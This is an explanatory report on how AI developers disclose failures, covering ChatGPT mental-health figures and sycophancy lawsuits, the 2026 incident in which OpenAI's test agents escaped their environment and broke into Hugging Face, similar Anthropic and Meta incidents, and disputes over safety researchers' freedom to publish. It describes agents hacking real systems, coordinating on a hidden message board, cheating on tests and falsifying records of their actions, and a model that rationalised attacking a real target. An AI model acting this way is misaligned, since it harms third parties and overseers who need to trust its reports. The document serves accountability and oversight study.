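On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates the percentage of users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
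|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. They also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill or suicidal without it. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. If its system wrongly flagged 0.02% of healthy users, those errors would make up more than a quarter of the figure for psychosis and mania.

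OpenAI opened the announcement by reporting that, compared with the August version, the new GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

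In OpenAI's automated test of mental health conversations, the share of answers meeting its standards rose far more, from 27% to 92%. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The older model was therefore bound to score poorly, and the rise probably overstates how much ordinary conversations improved.

No law is known to have required OpenAI to publish these numbers, and they were bound to make alarming headlines. OpenAI released them two months after the first lawsuit over a user's suicide, when reporters were already investigating the subject.

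### Lawsuits and investigations

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, in what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described as the first case of its kind against the company. By the end of January 2026, a California judge had grouped 13 such suits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A federal judge has allowed a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself to proceed.

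Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the California group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026. One of the newer cases concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the litigation is no longer only about that model. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The cases are still at an early stage, and the judge appointed the families' lead lawyers only in August.

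In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and user engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI replied that it took their concerns seriously and pointed to its age prediction and parental controls (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Eight states sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states describe sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also cite OpenAI's 2026 admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

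### Embarrassment or new information

OpenAI may have acted quickly in April 2025 because people were laughing at its product, or because it learned something from the complaints that its tests had missed. The second explanation has good support, since trial users had liked the update and the company had no release test that would have given a different result. People may enjoy praise for their own business idea and still find it absurd when a stranger posts a screenshot of the same praise. OpenAI could learn about that reaction from public complaints but not from thumbs-up counts.

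But OpenAI already knew that its models could be sycophantic. Its published rules for them discouraged sycophancy, and the company said staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2020, OpenAI employees had argued about Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Some users had come to depend on the app emotionally. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

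OpenAI appears to have ranked problems by expected damage to the company, fixing the conspicuous fault first and responding more slowly to delusions and suicidal users. The delay also has a practical explanation, since OpenAI could undo the April update by switching to a version it already had, whereas recognising psychosis meant defining it, consulting clinicians and retraining the model. This does not explain why OpenAI kept the March version as the default until August. It reportedly did so because of the model's performance, not its effect on the company's image.

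Complaints were also a poor guide to the worst harm. The people who emailed Altman in March were thrilled with ChatGPT, and someone who is delusional may well reward the chatbot for agreeing with them. When users did protest in August, they demanded the more flattering model back, and OpenAI restored it. A company that bases its priorities on complaints will fix annoying problems sooner than dangerous ones, whether or not it is worried about its reputation.

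New information therefore better explains the rollback itself. The claim that embarrassment determined which harms took priority is only an inference. Employees' accounts better support a third motive, growth, at least for the decision to release the update. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company pays attention to whether users return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

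### What the post-mortem admitted and promised

The account of 2 May was unusually frank about the release decision. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers, lacked a necessary test and told users too little about the update. The company left out the March emails, the higher return rate and the flattery that remained in the restored version. It also gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed, though after a week it may not have had one. OpenAI wrote that people had not used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier. Such use may have grown, but the company had begun studying users' emotional attachment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024.

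The post-mortem is weak evidence of how readily OpenAI discloses faults, because this one was already public and OpenAI could have concealed only the explanation for it.

Even OpenAI's first, less detailed account has been used against it in a lawsuit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the account's phrase "overly supportive but disingenuous" as an admission. The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team to rush out the original GPT-4o in 2024, but no court has established this.

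OpenAI promised six changes, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems, including personality, block a release | Very little, unless OpenAI reveals which releases it blocked |
| Add an opt-in trial phase "in some cases" | Whether a trial takes place, though OpenAI may skip it |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Almost nothing |
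| Improve automated tests and user trials | Only the tests and results OpenAI publishes |
| Test better whether models follow its behaviour rules | Only the tests and results OpenAI publishes |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Release notes, compared with changes users notice |

The first promise matters most, because it commits OpenAI to holding back a model on testers' judgement even when users like it, but it is also among the hardest to verify. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. That commitment is easier to check, because readers can notice if a later system card omits the results. They will have more trouble judging the scores, since OpenAI writes the tests itself and says they may change.

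## The Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face saw the damage before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Within 15 days of OpenAI's announcement of the break-in, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by models being tested.

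### From the attack to the announcement

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
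| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees give a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page one |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. The company did not yet know which model had powered the agent and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

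There is no sign that OpenAI suspected its own involvement when it contacted Hugging Face the next day. The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026) picked out this exchange as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

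OpenAI told the public one day after making the connection, far sooner than Google or Uber had disclosed their failures. But OpenAI would have had trouble keeping the incident secret. Hugging Face had the server name and law enforcement had a report, so the chance of exposure was probably far above the 25% break-even point in the earlier invented example. OpenAI may also have had a legal duty to report the attack. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed. It still deserves credit, because a company in its position could have spent weeks disputing the evidence while Hugging Face kept looking for an unknown attacker.

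### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker in the opening paragraph of its announcement but not in the headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

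The announcement gave few details about how OpenAI's controls had failed. Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, publicly asked for more (Forlini 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

At least one detail in OpenAI's first announcement needed correcting. The company had called the more capable of the two models involved a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon be able to use it. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype, "never intended for public release". It made the correction in a dated update above the original text, so readers could see what had changed. In the same update, it disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. *The Hugging Face hack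 is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sam Altman the next day whether the agents might have hacked more systems, he replied, "There could be, yeah."

On 5 August, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, the two employees who spoke at Black Hat, revealed that OpenAI had dealt with a similar incident in its own systems days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Media (2026). OpenAI had patched the flaw by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The first announcement did not mention the earlier incident. OpenAI's security staff had known about it since 5 July, though they may not have linked it to the attack by the time of the announcement.

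OpenAI gave the full list of missed warnings in its technical report on 26 August:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut it down, rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

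The repair in early July resembles a quiet fix, because OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaw but did not tell the public. However, the damage it knew of was to its own systems, and few companies announce every internal break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. If so, one team had information that the people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked. Ezell and Bucknall's category of information visibility covers this kind of failure, which can happen even when no one means to hide anything.

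OpenAI had strong reasons to care about its image because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forlini argued that its handling of the affair would probably affect the share price. A former employee told Forlini that friends still at OpenAI had become tight-lipped, and that the company had probably instructed them not to discuss the incident. The former employee, who was not named, was guessing about the instruction, and companies often restrict what staff can say during an investigation. Forlini also reported that many people praised OpenAI's candour. OpenAI's staff said the investigation had by then used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million.

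### The company's report and the outsiders' report

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. One of the three investigators was Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had publicly posted a long list of questions about the incident in July. The investigators published their findings on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report.

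OpenAI's report covers events from April to late July and the company's plan to prevent a repeat. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was much narrower. OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators report that nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI told them it chose those dates because agents first gained administrator access on 26 June and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

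The agreed questions limited the investigation more than the agreed dates did. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, nearly all about the agents. They did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had investigated. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators did not assess why staff had let the tests continue. Only OpenAI addressed this, conceding that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It did not explain the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

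In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report has a fuller chronology and more detail about the other services the agents used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report contained no code, unlike Hugging Face's own post-mortem, and omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about this. According to the outside report, those instructions included a direction to use one specified weakness and a warning that any other method would fail.

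The reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

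The outsiders' version is more alarming because it involves agents trying to deceive whatever is checking them. But OpenAI did not hide this. Its technical report mentions the attempts to tamper with records and adds that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that most agents already had the correct answer.

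OpenAI's tone varied too. In the blog post it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but in the technical report it described "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also stressed that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That may reassure customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those safeguards.

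### How independent the outside review was

OpenAI gave the investigators unusually good access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them. The investigators also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices and a selection of about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. This is better evidence of openness than the quick announcement, because a company that wanted only a favourable verdict could have stopped after the first visit, and no outsider is known to have had the power to demand the transcripts.

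OpenAI could still remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in a private version. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Much of that access was for having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read the transcripts. They warned that its descriptions of the agents might be too charitable.

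According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently called for outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack, and their remit did not cover its training.

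Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They said they stood by their conclusions nonetheless. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to protect its host's reputation, even if nobody asks it to. Contact with METR later figured in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

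### Anthropic's three incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

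Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to break-ins. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, supplied by the testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, a model got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

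Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself acted against its developers' intentions. A harness failure is easier for a company that sells models to acknowledge, because the company can repair a test set-up without casting doubt on its products.

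The false information about internet access supports Anthropic's diagnosis, but some of the evidence Anthropic published counts against it. In all four runs of the most serious incident, the model recognised at some point that the target was real and did not stop. The model that published the malicious software wrote that doing so would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of ideal behaviour. Readers can dispute the diagnosis only because Anthropic published these details.

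Anthropic also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and the comparison favoured Anthropic. It had found its incidents through its own review, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. These differences are relevant, but a company disclosing bad news would also want readers to know about them.

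Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's in one respect. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so no victim was looking for a culprit. But exposure was becoming more likely, because reporters were now interested in such incidents, and Irregular and the affected organisations had learned of these ones on 27 July. Anthropic also said it was in talks with METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

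### Meta's confirmation

Meta disclosed its incident only after a news report. On 5 August The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test and changed that company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the break-in later that day (Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, Reuters). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates The Information's story to 6 August, but CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* agrees with Reuters that Meta made its statement on Wednesday, 5 August.

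Meta said in a short statement that a mistake by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it had not involved a sophisticated attack. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Neither Reuters nor Fortune reported when the break-in took place, when Meta learned of it, or whether Meta had told the affected company.

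The confirmation came on the day Meta launched a coding agent and OpenAI spoke at Black Hat. The timing is consistent with impression offsetting but is poor evidence that Meta planned it, because The Information's story prompted the confirmation. Meta's comparison with other companies is better evidence that it tried to limit the damage, though the comparison was accurate.

### Why the disclosures came together

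In 2011, the economists Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer published *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, which presents a model in which one piece of bad news prompts the release of more. As in Dye's model, outsiders do not know whether a silent company has any evidence about itself. The 2011 model adds time, so a company can choose when to publish its evidence, and at some point public news arrives that affects what outsiders think of every company in the market.

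Companies with good evidence publish it before the news arrives. Those with mediocre or poor evidence wait, partly because good news might improve their standing without disclosure. Good news makes silence more attractive. If the news is bad, outsiders lower their opinion of every silent company, and those with mediocre evidence publish at once because silence now makes them look worse than their evidence would.

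In the earlier example from Dye's model, where a quarter of companies had no evidence, a company with a quality of 0.3 hid its result because outsiders rated silent companies at 0.33. Suppose a rival's failure convinces outsiders that quality ranges only from 0 to 0.8, rather than 0 to 1. They now rate a silent company at 0.27, so the company with 0.3 does better to publish. A company with 0.2 still hides its result, so after bad news, companies with milder problems are the first to disclose them.

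The effect depends on whether companies could have published before the news. If they could publish only afterwards, bad news would lower outsiders' expectations, but the companies' own evidence would also tend to be worse, so they would be no more likely to publish after bad news than after good news.

Some of what happened in July and August 2026 fits this model. OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders a reason to doubt every developer that ran similar tests. Anthropic then published incidents that were milder in some respects, and explained how they compared with OpenAI's. But in the model, a company already has the evidence when the bad news arrives. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until the review. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for such incidents, and it found them.

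That explanation fits Anthropic's dates better. A search for internet access in tests that were supposed to have none would produce results quickly, which could explain why suspicious transcripts turned up on the first day even if nobody knew where to look. The speed of the discovery also shows that Anthropic could have found the incidents months earlier if it had checked. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers had not been monitoring these tests in real time.

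Both explanations could be partly right, however, because searching for incidents and publishing them are separate decisions. Anthropic could have found the incidents and told only the affected organisations. OpenAI's announcement made publication less damaging, because Anthropic would not be the first developer to admit such a thing, and made silence riskier, because people were now asking. It is only an inference that this affected Anthropic's decision.

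OpenAI may fit the model most clearly. Some of its staff knew about the incidents of May and early July before Hugging Face announced the attack, but the company disclosed them only afterwards. The fit is imperfect if OpenAI is right that its leaders had not understood what those incidents meant. Meta's case is harder to judge without knowing when it learned of the break-in. Irregular may have discovered the problem while following up Anthropic's report, which would favour the simpler explanation.

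Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two.

| Evidence | If developers were holding findings back | If OpenAI's news made them look |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest internal message about each break-in | Before 21 July | After 21 July |
| Seriousness of what they publish | Milder incidents, with the worst still hidden | Whatever the search finds, including the worst |
| New reviews after 21 July | Not needed, because staff already know | Several, some of which find nothing |
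| Disclosures when no rival has had bad news | Few | As many as continued checking turns up |

Internal messages would be the most useful evidence, but outsiders do not have them. The METR review that Anthropic described would not supply them, because transcripts and access to the models can show what the models did but not what the staff knew. Irregular's records might be more useful, since the company worked on the tests for both Anthropic and Meta and should know when it told each of them about the connection.

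## OpenAI and Google: who may publish or speak about safety

METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's agents closely because OpenAI let them question its researchers. Much of what outsiders know about safety inside AI companies comes from employees, who usually need the company's approval to publish and may lose their jobs or shares if they speak without it. Google and OpenAI have both tightened these controls at times, and some people who worked under the controls dispute the companies' reasons for tightening them.

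### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google already checked its researchers' papers before publication, for trade secrets among other things. In 2020 it added a review for "sensitive topics", as Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that December in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political views. Google explained on an internal web page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

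Reuters found several papers that changed under review. A senior manager told researchers writing about the systems that recommend videos and articles to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide the real challenges. They then removed every reference to Google's products, including one to YouTube. Another paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers cut a passage on how this might break copyright or privacy law, but Google still published the technical finding.

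That same month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work to reduce them. The paper came out in 2021, and the dispute probably made it far better known.

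Google declined to comment on the Reuters article. Dean had told staff that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its reviews, because too many checks could become cumbersome. Google's web page shows that reputation was one purpose of the new review, but not whether reputation or legal risk led to any particular cut.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Five years later, Heikkilä and Morris of the Financial Times interviewed current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, for *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025). They reported that the laboratory now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

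One employee said Google DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini, Google's model, was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it routinely publishes them after giving the responsible company time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

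A six-month embargo mostly protects trade secrets, which lose much of their value over that time. Trade secrecy does less to explain the two blocked papers. Hiding an unfavourable comparison protects both Gemini's image and its sales. A paper on ChatGPT's faults might have helped Google commercially, so blocking it suggests concern about how Google would look. But both accounts come from a single unnamed person.

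In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that the number of papers Google DeepMind published fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest two reasons, neither of which concerns reputation: the laboratory may be deliberately publishing less to protect its competitive position, and its new role as the developer of Gemini leaves less room for pure research.

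### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox described it in May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than the rest of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, left in April 2024 without signing and expected to lose a large sum.

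Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaint or had signed it. Dye's model has the same uncertainty, but in this case OpenAI's agreements helped to create it.

Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism.

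Non-disparagement agreements exist to protect a company's reputation, so that motive needs less evidence here than most motives do. They are common in severance deals, but OpenAI's was unusual because it put employees' vested equity at risk. Nobody can tell how many safety concerns it kept private, since some signers would have had nothing to report and others would have kept quiet anyway.

### Who decides what OpenAI's researchers publish

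After OpenAI withdrew the agreements, it still controlled what papers current employees could publish. In August 2024 Kokotajlo said there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was suitable to publish (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He estimated that departures had cut the staff working on such risks from about 30 to about 16.

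An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial, but did not address the claim about communications staff. Kokotajlo is a named witness who had worked at OpenAI for about two years, but Goldman's article gives no example of a paper that those staff changed or stopped.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left that October. He said the company's limits on what he could publish had become increasingly restrictive, according to Fortune (2024). He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously once he was outside the industry, because they often dismissed such warnings from insiders as hype. Brundage's own post was milder than Kokotajlo's criticism. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable for a company, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's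 rules.

OpenAI's economists later made a similar complaint. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025), Maxwell Zeff of Wired cited four people who said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI.

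Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should still talk about hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could delay publication of problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. OpenAI told Wired that the team's analysis helps the public understand where AI brings benefits and where it may cause disruption.

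### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

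OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the researchers responded in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and also published the letter.

Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but he was told in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR". The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge.

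Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company had given her that access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

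Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the corporation's "near-term interests". The letter says that board members and executives supported his work on monitorability, that he checked with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model, Astra.

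OpenAI rejects this account of its motives. On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An internal memo from a research leader made the same denial and praised the three researchers' safety work.

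OpenAI has been less clear about METR. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny, however, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that such sharing was part of the case against at least one of those dismissed.

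The rules may have been unclear. The researchers' letter describes the investigation of the attack as "without precedent" and says internal policies "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak could have broken a new rule while believing he was following normal practice. OpenAI could still have considered the breach serious, because someone in his position handled details of security weaknesses and unreleased models. Unclear rules would not explain Wang's dismissal, which she says had nothing to do with outside evaluators.

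OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or which policies they broke, and no outsider is known to have reviewed the evidence. Employers often keep such details private to protect staff and confidential material, but without them outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation.

All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow AI development. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but it would mean little if many colleagues posted similar things and kept their jobs. It would be more useful to compare the three with employees who broke the same information rules without speaking publicly, but only OpenAI could do that.

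OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired two researchers for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had objected to his sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In both disputes, the company accused researchers of mishandling information, and the researchers described their actions as ordinary consultation.

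### Contact with outside evaluators

The three researchers fear that OpenAI may use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". Wang expects the remaining staff to conclude that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". But OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also agreed with the letter's request to place auditors inside the company.

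Both predictions could come true if OpenAI signed more contracts while its researchers became more careful about what they told the auditors. METR and Redwood Research got most of their transcripts by pointing out gaps, and an employee who is afraid of sharing too much may not help an auditor find those gaps, even if the contract allows it. But a precise contract could protect staff better than the improvised arrangements of July and August, because they would know in advance what they could share.

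Outsiders would therefore learn less from the number of contracts than from what the auditors could see, whether they could talk to researchers without a manager present, and who could remove passages from their reports. The dispute had reached Congress by the end of the month, when 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

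### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, staff at both companies had found models far more powerful than the public ones hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

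OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

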